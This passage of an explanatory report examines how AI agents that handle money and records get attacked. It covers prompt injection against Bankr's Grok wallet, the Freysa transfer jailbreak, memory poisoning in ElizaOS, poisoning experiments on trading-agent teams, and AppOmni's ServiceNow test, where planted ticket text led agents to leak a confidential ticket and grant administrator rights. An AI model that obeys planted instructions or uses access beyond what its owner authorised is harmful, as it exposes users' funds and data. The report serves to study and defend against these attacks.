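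A limit is also useless if an attacker can lift it. *Why AI Agents Keep Getting Their Crypto Stolen* (insumermodel, 2026) claims that the membership token let the wallet bypass the standard transfer limits. The article also says there were no transfer limits, which seems to contradict this claim, and its publisher sells a competing way to authorise transactions. Even if the claim is wrong, it is sensible to widen a wallet's permissions only when its owner agrees.

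A list of approved recipients would have blocked the transfer, as long as the attacker's address wasn't on it. Bankr's version makes each new address wait 24 hours by default, which would delay even an attacker who managed to add his own. The wait also prevents owners from paying someone new on the spot, which is much of the appeal of paying people through social media.

Recipient lists also work against attacks in which the order itself is genuine. Zealynx describes research by Princeton and the Sentient Foundation on ElizaOS, software for building cryptocurrency agents. An attacker plants a false record in the agent's stored history through one channel, such as the chat service Discord. When the owner later orders a transfer through another channel, the agent retrieves the false record and sends the money to the attacker. Checking who gave the order doesn't prevent this, because the order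 did come from the owner, but a recipient list still stops the payment.

Whether a confirmation step would have stopped the transfer depends on where Bankr asked for confirmation. If it had asked on X, the attacker could have got Grok to post "yes". Grok could not have answered a request on Bankr's website. According to the founder, nobody at xAI looked after the wallet, so probably no one would have answered that request and the tokens would not have moved.

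Owners of Bankr wallets change their limits by logging in to Bankr's website with their X account. Nobody had deliberately set up Grok's wallet, and it had no administrator to change its optional settings, so only the defaults could have protected it.

As with the unwanted share purchase, these controls need to be in ordinary code, not in the model's instructions. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa instructed it never to transfer its funds, then invited people to pay for a chance to make it do so. Zealynx reports that 481 attempts failed. The next one got Freysa to treat its function for approving transfers as if it were for incoming money, and the sender won about $47,000. A limit in code can also catch accidents. John describes one in which a developer's bot misread a request and sent a stranger its entire holding of one token, worth $250,000.

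### Fourteen more wallets

Later in May an attacker gained access to 14 Bankr wallets. Bankr halted transactions after the first reports and promised to reimburse the affected users in full, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Under that promise, the users don't have to depend on the thief to return the money, as the DRB community did, but the transfers are not reversed and Bankr takes on the loss.

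The cause is not established, and Bankr was still investigating when it announced the reimbursement. The attacker could have got into the wallets through another planted instruction or by stealing keys or login sessions, so the timing alone does not show a link to the Grok incident.

These two possibilities need different fixes. If another agent relayed a planted instruction, Bankr needs to check where orders originate. If the attacker stole a key or took over a login session, that check wouldn't have caught the orders, because they would have appeared to come from the owner. Spending limits help in both cases, provided the attacker can't change them. According to Bankr's guide, an API key can't alter a wallet's limits, so a thief with a stolen API key could take at most $500 a day from a wallet on the default settings. A thief with the owner's website login might be able to raise the limit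 first.

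## Teams of trading agents: how a false signal reaches an order

Bankr sent Grok's tokens because someone had planted an order where Bankr would act on it. False information alone can lead a team of trading agents to place a bad order, even if nobody has planted one. If one agent reads a wrong earnings figure and passes it on, the later agents can all do their jobs properly and still buy ten times too many shares.

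Much of the research on such teams builds on *TradingAgents* (2024), which copies the structure of a trading firm and gives each job to a separate language-model agent.

### What each agent passes on

Analyst agents read the company's accounts, the news, social media and prices, and each writes a report. Researcher agents debate the reports, one arguing for buying and one against. A trader agent proposes an order based on the outcome, and a risk manager agent compares the order with how much risk the firm is willing to take. In the version that *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) describes, a fund manager agent gives the final approval. In other versions, the risk manager does.

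| Handoff | What it carries | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Source to analyst | Articles, accounts, posts and prices | Whatever the analyst's search did not return |
| Analyst to researchers | A written summary | Exact figures, dates and the source of each claim |
| Researchers to trader | Arguments for and against | Facts that neither side used |
| Trader to risk manager | Buy, sell or hold, often with a size | The reasons for the size |
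| Risk manager to market | An approved order | Everything except the share, the direction and the quantity |

Suppose a company reports quarterly earnings of $1.02 per share when investors expected $1.00. An analyst agent might summarise this as "earnings beat expectations", and the next agent can't tell from those words whether the company beat them by 2% or 20%. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a team has to compress what it knows into messages. A single agent avoids some of this loss of detail because everything it has read stays in one running record.

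Even a carefully structured message can omit where a fact came from. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general specification for trading teams in which every message has an identifier, sender, receiver, type, time and content. The sender is the agent that wrote the message, so the risk manager can confirm that a claim came from the news analyst. But it learns which article the analyst relied on only if the analyst mentions it in the content.

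### Experiments that corrupt one stage

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on four roles in a team of trading agents, one role at a time, and recorded how often the final decision changed. The analyst agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini and the rest on the larger GPT-4.1. The team traded Bitcoin and the shares of Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Apple in a simulation covering 61 trading days from January to March 2026. The models' training data ended before then, so they couldn't have remembered how prices moved.

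For each asset and day, the researchers compared the team's decision on clean inputs with its decision under attack. They counted only the days when the clean decision differed from the one the attacker wanted.

| Corrupted agent | What the attacker did | Changed to "sell" | Changed to "buy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Replaced 10% of articles with false stories | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social-media analyst | Added instructions to 10% of posts | 29.8% | 24.0% |
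| Researcher | Told one debater to push for the attacker's choice | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Replaced its instructions with ones that reverse its decisions | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | Added a false order from above suspending the risk rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Na and colleagues warn against giving one agent both the safety check and the final decision, because no later agent can catch its errors. The risk manager in this team had both roles, and the attacker could write directly into its input, so the researchers don't conclude that risk managers are weaker than other agents. Feeding the team false news had much less effect. Even when 80% of the articles were false, the attack produced the desired "buy" on only 30.6% of the days counted.

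Changing a decision often lost the account no money. For example, an order to sell has no effect when the account holds no shares. In a simulated account of $100,000, the median successful attack on the risk manager left the final balance unchanged, and the average loss per attempt was $43. Sustained attacks did more damage. With clean inputs, a version of the team that decided by majority vote beat buying and holding by 12.3 percentage points. Under a sustained false-news attack, its lead shrank to 0.3 points.

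In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) also corrupted the agents' information about their own accounts. They gave each agent $5,000 in a simulation without trading fees and replayed one October's prices for about 100 Nasdaq-100 stocks. One type of agent chose its own tools and steps, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order.

The flexible agent gained 7.81% over the month without a news feed and 11.59% with genuine news. Fabricated news reduced its gain to 5.26%, less than it made without a news feed.

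Falsifying the fixed-sequence agent's record of its holdings did far more harm. Yan and colleagues altered the figures the agent saw so that it always appeared to own certain shares, and it kept selling them after they were gone. The simulation allowed short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less), so each extra sale added to a bet against a rising market. The account ended the month with $1,928.82, a loss of about 61%. A separate file held the true record of every trade, and checking it before each order would have exposed the error.

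Similar tampering raised the flexible agent's return to 9.83%. The tampered data showed that the agent held none of one stock, so it kept buying, and the price happened to rise. An owner who judged the system by its profits would have seen no sign of a fault.

The size of these gains and losses depends heavily on the month. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that found the same weakness in other research. Some researchers had tested trading models over short periods of rising prices or on data the models had seen in training. The repeated buying and selling is better evidence than the gains and losses, because it follows directly from the false holdings.

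*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) measured the size of orders that followed planted information, over roughly 10,000 trading decisions. Each planted item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power in the direction the attacker chose. According to the paper, strict trading policies resist attacks on an agent's instructions, but false information can get past them by looking like ordinary news.

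### How two swapped digits set the size of an order

Suppose a news article swaps two digits and reports the company's earnings as $1.20 per share instead of $1.02, when investors had expected $1.00. A fund with $10 million uses a team of agents to trade the company's shares, which cost $50 each. The trader agent invests 0.5% of the fund for each percentage point by which earnings beat expectations, up to 10% of the fund.

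| | True figure | False figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per share | $1.02 | $1.20 |
| Amount above expectations | 2% | 20% |
| Share of the fund invested | 1% | 10% |
| Size of the order | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Number of shares | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Loss if the share price falls 5% | $5,000 | $50,000 |

The news analyst copies $1.20 into its summary. One researcher argues that profits are growing fast, and the other replies that such growth can't last. Neither questions the figure, because both have read the same summary. The trader applies its rule correctly. The risk manager sees an order worth 10% of the fund, which is within the limit, and approves it.

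Before the trader sets the order's size, ordinary code can fetch the earnings figure from the company's own filing and compare it with the one in the summary. The reported $1.20 is about 18% above the true $1.02, so a check with a 1% tolerance would hold the order.

For this to work, the analyst must pass on the figure in a separate field, along with the quarter and the type of earnings. Companies often publish both an official earnings figure and an adjusted one that leaves out unusual costs, and comparing one with the other would cause false alarms.

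The check also takes time, and a fund that trades on news wants to buy before others do. The filing may appear after the first reports. As a compromise, the fund could place a small order on the unconfirmed figure and wait for the filing before buying more. Capping orders based on unconfirmed news at 1% of the fund would have limited the first order to $100,000.

Published designs generally lack such a check. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, reviewed 15 of them and found none that both recorded where a news item came from and compared it with other sources. Seven of the 15 had released code, but none of that code enforced a maximum position, or an automatic sale after a set loss, outside the language model. The released code also could not place real orders, so the missing limits do no harm until someone connects it to a broker.

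Wang and Saxena also tested three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on a real hoax. In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of the American technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold their whole position after reading the release.

### Which team structures contain an error

Dividing work among agents can also improve the result. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same total reasoning budget and using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One of their six sets of tasks was financial analysis at the level of a junior analyst, in which the agents searched news and company filings but did not trade.

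The single agent averaged a success rate of 34.9% on the finance tasks. A team with an orchestrator reached 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. These tasks suit a team because one agent can study filings while another reads about regulation. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent.

The same experiments produced two figures for error amplification, 17.2 for independent agents whose answers nobody compared and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from the agents' logs to measure the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model of success across all the tasks, the log-based figure had no significant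 effect of its own.

Those tests involved accidental errors, while Sua and colleagues tested teams under attack. They fed false, uniformly negative posts about Apple to the social-media analyst and simulated trading in Apple shares during November 2021. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini. In the larger teams, several coordinator agents combined the analysts' reports and had to reach a joint view.

| Structure | Change in the month's return, 30% of posts false | Change in the month's return, 75% of posts false |
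|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.6 points | −5.4 points |
| One coordinator | −3.2 points | −4.4 points |
| Two coordinators that exchange views | −1.4 points | −1.4 points |
| One coordinator looks for reasons to buy, another for reasons to sell | −0.6 points | −1.3 points |
| Three coordinators, each with a different pair of sources | −0.6 points | −0.8 points |

In the design with three coordinators, one coordinator used the news and the accounts, neither of which the attacker had touched. This was presumably the coordinator whose forecasts barely moved under attack. The agent that made the final decision had instructions to give less weight to outlying views and more to views that agreed with each other.

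The more elaborate teams again did better when the test was repeated with another model, Qwen2.5-7B. However, the team with one coordinator lost more than the single agent when 60% or more of the posts were false, so adding a coordinator does not guarantee protection. Both tests covered one stock in one month. GPT-4o mini's training data also extends beyond November 2021, so it may have included information about how Apple's shares moved.

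How well majority voting blocks a false signal depends even more on circumstances. Na and colleagues had three analysts vote and corrupted the one that read the news. The attack succeeded on 0.7% of the days counted when the attacker wanted a sale, but on 44.2% when the attacker wanted a purchase. On many days another analyst already favoured buying, so the false vote completed the majority. Corrupting two analysts raised the success rate for purchases to 68.7%.

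All the teams still resisted attacks better than a single agent did. Across three attacks aimed at a purchase, the single agent running on GPT-4.1 made the decision the attacker wanted 70.2% of the time, compared with 29.1% to 48.1% for the teams.

### When many firms read the same news

The errors of many traders partly cancel out if they are independent, since one buys too much while another buys too little, but not if everyone makes the same mistake. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models make the same mistakes by looking at the part of each model's trades that was not explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value.

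If this part has variance σ² (a measure of its spread) and an average correlation ρ between traders, the variance of the average over *N* traders is (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ². Adding traders shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second.

Seven models responded to the same 64 market scenarios, and more capable pairs of models behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to how alike they behaved, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee varied trading. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over more models couldn't bring it below 0.010. The calculated variance for an average of ten models is about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they had acted independently.

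Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In another test, every model saw the same eight comments falsely claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When models did all the trading, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test didn't measure the effect of false information alone.

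Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 agents that made decisions like those of the three models they had tested. One fake headline crashed the market in every run. In 300 headline runs, the market never triggered the pause that American exchanges apply when a large stock's price moves too far. In a separate test without an attacker, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed both effects. The headline crash depended on every agent selling its whole position in one order at almost the same moment, which real funds with different holdings and schedules might not do.

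Herding can also be hard to see from inside one firm. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) shows mathematically that, in its model, more herding makes periods of market stress last longer. But a trader that follows the herd is itself under stress only briefly, because it sells part of its holding in each bad period until nothing is left. If it sells a quarter of its maximum holding each time, its stress can last at most four periods.

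Agents behaved less uniformly in other simulations. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B produced severe price bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the asset almost exactly at its true value. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that each model had its own way of forecasting and that a mixture of models could make prices more volatile. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), the models ended with more similar portfolio values than human traders did, but generally kept prices near the true value. How similarly agents behave is therefore not enough to determine whether a market will be stable.

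A mixture of models may also be less varied than it looks. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026), managers from four model families all delegated research to sub-agents that ran on the same few models. One of these, GPT-5.5, accounted for about 60% of the recorded research steps.

The correlation between models was measured, but the crashes happened only in simulations. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, treats market simulations as a way to generate hypotheses. Real agents are already trading. Wang and Saxena cite a figure of more than 150,000 agent-run accounts at the American broker Robinhood by September 2026, though this figure does not show whether the accounts trade alike.

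The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors financial risks for the G20 group of large economies, warned in October 2025 that herd-like behaviour could follow if too many institutions used the same AI models and specialised hardware, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to A-Team Insight, the FSB planned further work on algorithmic trading and on areas where market behaviour may become correlated.

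In June 2026 the FSB published a consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It proposes 12 practices for individual institutions, including human oversight and checks on data and performance, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the FSB's worry about the most powerful new models that month was a sharp rise in cyber risk.

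According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned publicly in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. To test that warning against real trading, regulators would need records showing which orders came from agents and which models and news sources those agents used.

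## Knight Capital: 45 minutes of unchecked orders

Regulators do have detailed records of an older trading failure that involved no AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and ultimately lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying those findings.

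### A reused flag and a missing count

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Such a router has to track how much of each parent order it has filled. If a parent order is for 1,000 shares and the router buys 100 at a time, it must stop after ten purchases.

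An old function in the router, Power Peg, once kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step earlier in the router's code without retesting Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

In 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes/no marker attached to an order. "Yes" meant that the order belonged to the exchange's programme on a server with the new code, but it still meant "run Power Peg" on a server with the old code.

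Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody noticed. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's software detected that the parent orders had been filled but didn't send that information to the router.

### From the first warning to the last order

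The first signs came before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, as the router processed some orders for pre-market trading, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market.

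The team made things worse when it attempted a repair by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. Removing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault, but it is only safe if the systems on both sides of the handoff go back to the old meaning together.

| | Total | Average |
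|---|---|---|
| Parent orders that triggered the fault | 212 | |
| Executions (completed trades) | Over 4 million | About 18,900 per parent order, or 1,480 a second |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million | About 1.9 million per parent order |
| Unwanted positions | $3.5 billion bought in 80 stocks, $3.15 billion sold short in 74 | About $148 million a minute |
| Loss | Over $460 million | About $10.2 million a minute |

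The order gives the number of child orders only as "millions". The press release, SEC (2013), gives it as more than 4 million, which is the order's figure for executions. The numbers of child orders and executions can differ, because an exchange can fill one order in several pieces or not at all.

The loss per minute is the final loss divided by the time the router was running. Knight did not know its loss when the orders stopped, since the total depended on the prices at which it could close its positions. Its own trading had moved some of those prices. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors who traded these shares got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

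The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In July 2013 its parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO.

### The check each handoff lacked

The failure involved several handoffs, some between programs and some between programs and people.

| Handoff | What went wrong | Missing check |
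|---|---|---|
| Technician to servers | One of eight servers kept the old code | A second technician to compare all eight |
| Order system to router | The flag had two meanings | A test that every server read the flag the same way |
| Order system back to router | News that the parent order was full never arrived | A stop when the router had no up-to-date count |
| Router to exchanges | Child orders far exceeded the parent orders | A comparison of orders going out with orders coming in |
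| Email system to staff | 97 messages went unheeded | A person or program responsible for acting on them |
| Position monitor to staff | Staff saw the positions but not the limits | An automatic alert, or a block on further orders |

Knight's router was genuine and had permission to trade, so checking its identity and authority would not have helped. The child orders were wrong and out of date, because each was based on a parent order that the market had already filled. The router's job was to send small pieces of larger orders, so any single child order could have looked normal, and the error showed only in the total.

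The SEC thought that either a written procedure for double-checking the installation or acting on the emails could have prevented the event. It also faulted Knight for not retesting Power Peg in 2005. The SEC made these judgements with hindsight. Nobody in 2005 could have known that a later team would reuse the flag, which is why the SEC put so much weight on the final check before orders reached the market.

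### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule about that final check in November 2010, and it first took effect in July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the notice that introduced it, applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers that access. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires financial controls that reject an order before it enters the market if it

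- would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- exceeds sensible limits on price or size, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
- appears to duplicate another order.

Further controls must block trades that break other regulations and keep unapproved people off the trading systems. Staff who watch for misconduct must receive reports of completed trades immediately. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that it complies with the rule.

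These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer may run its own trading program through a broker, but it can't loosen the limits that apply to its orders. The rule lets a broker delegate some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and better placed to carry them out, though the first broker remains responsible. The broker can't delegate the credit, capital, price, size and duplicate checks.

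The rule doesn't specify where in the software the checks must run, but Knight's case shows why they need to be separate from the trading program and run after it. Knight had several controls on orders before they reached the router, but the error arose inside the router. A limit inside the faulty code would have been little help, because the code already had one, the count of completed shares, and Knight had accidentally disabled it seven years earlier.

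### What Knight had in place

None of Knight's limits could stop the router. The cap on how far an order's price could differ from the market price did not apply to orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included the 212 parent orders. The monitoring tool recorded trades only after they happened, did not display limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady pace, they passed that limit in less than a second. An automatic block would have stopped the router long before 45 minutes had passed, though orders already sent could still have added to the loss. However, a block set too low also holds up genuine customer orders. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's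 strategies, based on their profits and losses.

Knight had some warning from a smaller accident in October 2011. One of its trading desks tested its disaster recovery over a weekend and kept producing price quotes from the test data on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added the test data to a checklist, but didn't ask whether other systems could also send bad orders.

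The firm's compliance review had the same weakness. Staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In the certificate for 2012, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC called the certification defective, but said the defect was unintentional.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was about 2.6% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their routers.

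### How far the rule carries over to AI agents

The market access rule suits AI agents in one respect, because its limits on orders don't depend on anyone understanding how a program arrived at them. A broker can reject an order for 10 million shares without knowing whether it came from a person, a fixed formula or a language model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct.

| Fault | Would the rule's limits stop it? |
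|---|---|
| An agent sends the same order thousands of times | Yes, as duplicates or at the capital limit |
| An agent adds three zeros to an order | Yes, if the result exceeds the size or credit limit |
| An agent buys 10 shares because another agent planted the instruction | No |
| An agent invests 10% of a fund because two digits in an earnings figure were swapped | Only if the broker's limit for that fund is lower |
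| Agents at many brokers sell the same share after one false headline | Not if each customer and broker stays within its own limits |

The first fault resembles Knight's, as does that of the simulated agent that kept selling shares it no longer owned. The orders in the later rows can be ordinary in price and size. The 10-share order in Unit 42's test would pass every financial check in the rule, and the agent was using the account of a real customer who was allowed to trade.

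This is partly because the rule's financial controls are meant to limit the broker's exposure, and the SEC's wider aim was to protect other firms and the market. A customer with $5,000 in cash can lose all of it on a false instruction without exceeding a credit limit, and the broker loses nothing. Protecting the customer requires a separate spending limit, like the ones Bankr now offers.

Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, which Knight's router did not do, comes closer to catching a false instruction. If a user asks an agent to buy 100 shares of one company, ordinary code can record the request and reject any order that would take the total above 100 shares or buy shares of another company. This works only when the original request contains a definite quantity. An instruction such as "invest this sensibly" gives the code nothing to compare orders with, so the owner has to fall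 back on general limits.

Limits on total losses are also slow to catch small, repeated errors. An agent that makes one small bad trade a day may take months to reach a threshold that Knight's router would have passed in seconds.

### What regulators have said about agents that trade

According to the Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*, the trading platform Moomoo began letting private investors' agents trade in April 2026, and its American chief executive estimated that these agents could account for some 20% of its volume by the end of the year. The estimate comes from a company that sells the service.

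The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American brokers, states in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that its existing rules and the securities laws apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The risks it lists include agents acting beyond what the user intended or authorised, and reasoning in so many steps that nobody can trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to require human oversight and how to restrict what the agent can do.

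*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, includes agents that devise and execute trading strategies among the types that brokers are beginning to explore. FINRA's chart of these types, *Types of AI Agents* (2026), carries a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and does not relieve firms of existing ones. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, likewise says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". None of these sources sets a numerical limit on how much an agent may trade.

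The SEC has left more undecided. In a letter of 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended order-size limits, position limits or approval procedures for agents. They also asked whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on outdated or manipulated information or on prompt injections. According to the letter, brokers state in their disclosures that they don't supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect.

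Such a disclosure may bear on who is liable for a bad decision. But it doesn't release a broker with market access from checking the orders, because the market access rule, as worded, makes no exception for orders from outside software. The letter asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on a personal blog (elmerdata.ai, 2026), had found no public reply by 13 August. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, appears to favour a gradual approach. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, he praised the way the SEC let electronic trading systems develop in the 1990s before it wrote a framework for them.

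European guidance is more specific about which systems count. On 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued non-binding guidance for national supervisors. ESMA (2026) gave the growing use of AI in algorithmic trading as a reason for including a section on it. The guidance also followed a review that ESMA and national regulators carried out after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They reviewed pre-trade controls, the automatic checks an order must pass before it reaches the market. Most firms had these controls but applied them in different ways and not always robustly.

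Under ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm is trading algorithmically if a computer decides an order's timing, price, quantity or anything else beyond where to send it, even if a person approves each order. The definition excludes a program that only alerts a human trader to an opportunity, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic. A news analyst agent in a team of trading agents would probably be covered, because ESMA includes signals that influence an algorithm's decisions even if the program producing them places no orders.

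The briefing also covers handoffs between companies. An investment firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm must also comply with the EU's algorithmic trading rules.

Firms have to retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA suggests they consider retesting when they retrain a machine-learning component or switch to another data feed. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. But a test of Knight's new code alone would have revealed nothing wrong, because the code worked on all seven servers that received it.

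The EU's trading rules for investment firms don't explicitly mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider its influence in their annual self-assessments, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. No Swedish authority is responsible for supervising an agent that a private investor builds for personal use, according to Realtid's *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI*. An investor who connects one to a brokerage account therefore has to set and check its instructions alone.

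## ServiceNow: a workplace agent that enlists a more powerful one

A broker can refuse an order that is too large, but a change to a help-desk ticket has no price or size to check. Office software therefore relies mainly on permissions, which set who may read or change each record. In November 2025 AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, showed that an attacker could get around those permissions in ServiceNow by planting text. ServiceNow is a platform used by 8,400 businesses, according to SecurityBrief.

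Companies use ServiceNow to handle internal requests. For example, when an employee reports a broken laptop, the platform stores the report as a ticket, which staff assign, update and close. Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, includes agents that sort tickets, change records and send email. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* also lists Now Assist products for accounts payable, procurement and contract management.

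### How the agents find one another

ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents* gives a password reset as an example of agents working together. One agent interprets the request, a second verifies the account, a third runs a security check and a fourth resets the password. A designer can set this sequence in advance, but agent discovery also lets an agent get help from another agent that nobody placed in the same workflow.

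Two components arrange this in the background. The ReAct engine manages the work, and when the current agent can't finish a task, it has the Orchestrator search for one that can. AppOmni found that discovery depended on three conditions, and that ServiceNow's default settings met all of them:

- the language model had to support discovery, as both models on offer did
- the agents had to belong to the same team, and the platform put all agents on one chat assistant into a single team
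- each agent had to be "discoverable", a status the platform gave it on publication

An administrator who published two agents to the same assistant had therefore connected them, perhaps without knowing it.

### The test with two tickets

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, used two agents that come with the platform. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. Only an administrator could use either.

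Costello then created an ordinary user who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, he submitted a ticket containing an instruction to copy the text of a confidential ticket into the new ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker leaves the instruction in a stored record, and it takes effect when someone else's agent reads it.

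Nothing happened until the administrator used the first agent on the new ticket. That agent had no tool for changing records, so the platform found the second agent, which copied the confidential text into the new ticket. Because the ordinary user owned the ticket, they could read the text.

In other tests, Costello got an agent to make an ordinary user an administrator. Where the platform could send email, he also got an agent to send data outside the company. He gives no success rate for any of these attacks. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, classifies the finding as research, not an incident. It also found no published safety evaluations or outside tests of ServiceNow's agents.

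By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation. ServiceNow's access rules stopped the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket, but the second agent could open it because it was acting for the administrator. That made it a confused deputy, like the assistant in Unit 42's test that bought shares.

In Costello's test, both agents had the administrator's permissions, and the second was more powerful only because it had a tool for changing records. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* instead describes a low-privileged agent recruiting a high-privileged one. Turning off discovery keeps the first agent from reaching the record-changing tool, while narrower permissions protect the confidential ticket even if the planted text reaches an agent that has the tool.

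### Why the injection filter did not stop it

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. It uses a language model trained to recognise known tricks, such as role play, persuasion and instructions to ignore other instructions. ServiceNow warns that it may miss some attempts.

A request to consult another ticket before finishing this one resembles what colleagues write in tickets every day. The wording doesn't reveal that its author has no right to see the other ticket. Ordinary code could check the access rules, but only if the platform kept track of who wrote the instruction. OpenAI similarly advises companies that untrusted content should not be able to authorise consequential actions on its own.

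The filter may have detected the attack without blocking it. In July 2025, ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* described a feature that logged attempts and could optionally block them. AppOmni says the protection was on, but doesn't say whether Costello had chosen blocking or whether the log recorded the attempt. If the feature was set only to log attempts, it would not have stopped the agents from copying the text.

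### Product flaw or customer error?

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. TechRadar also reports that ServiceNow "won't be making any changes", citing The Hacker News, but The Hacker News report doesn't say that. Costello told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and followed from the default options. The two companies therefore agree on how the software works, but who should have made the settings safe remains an open question.

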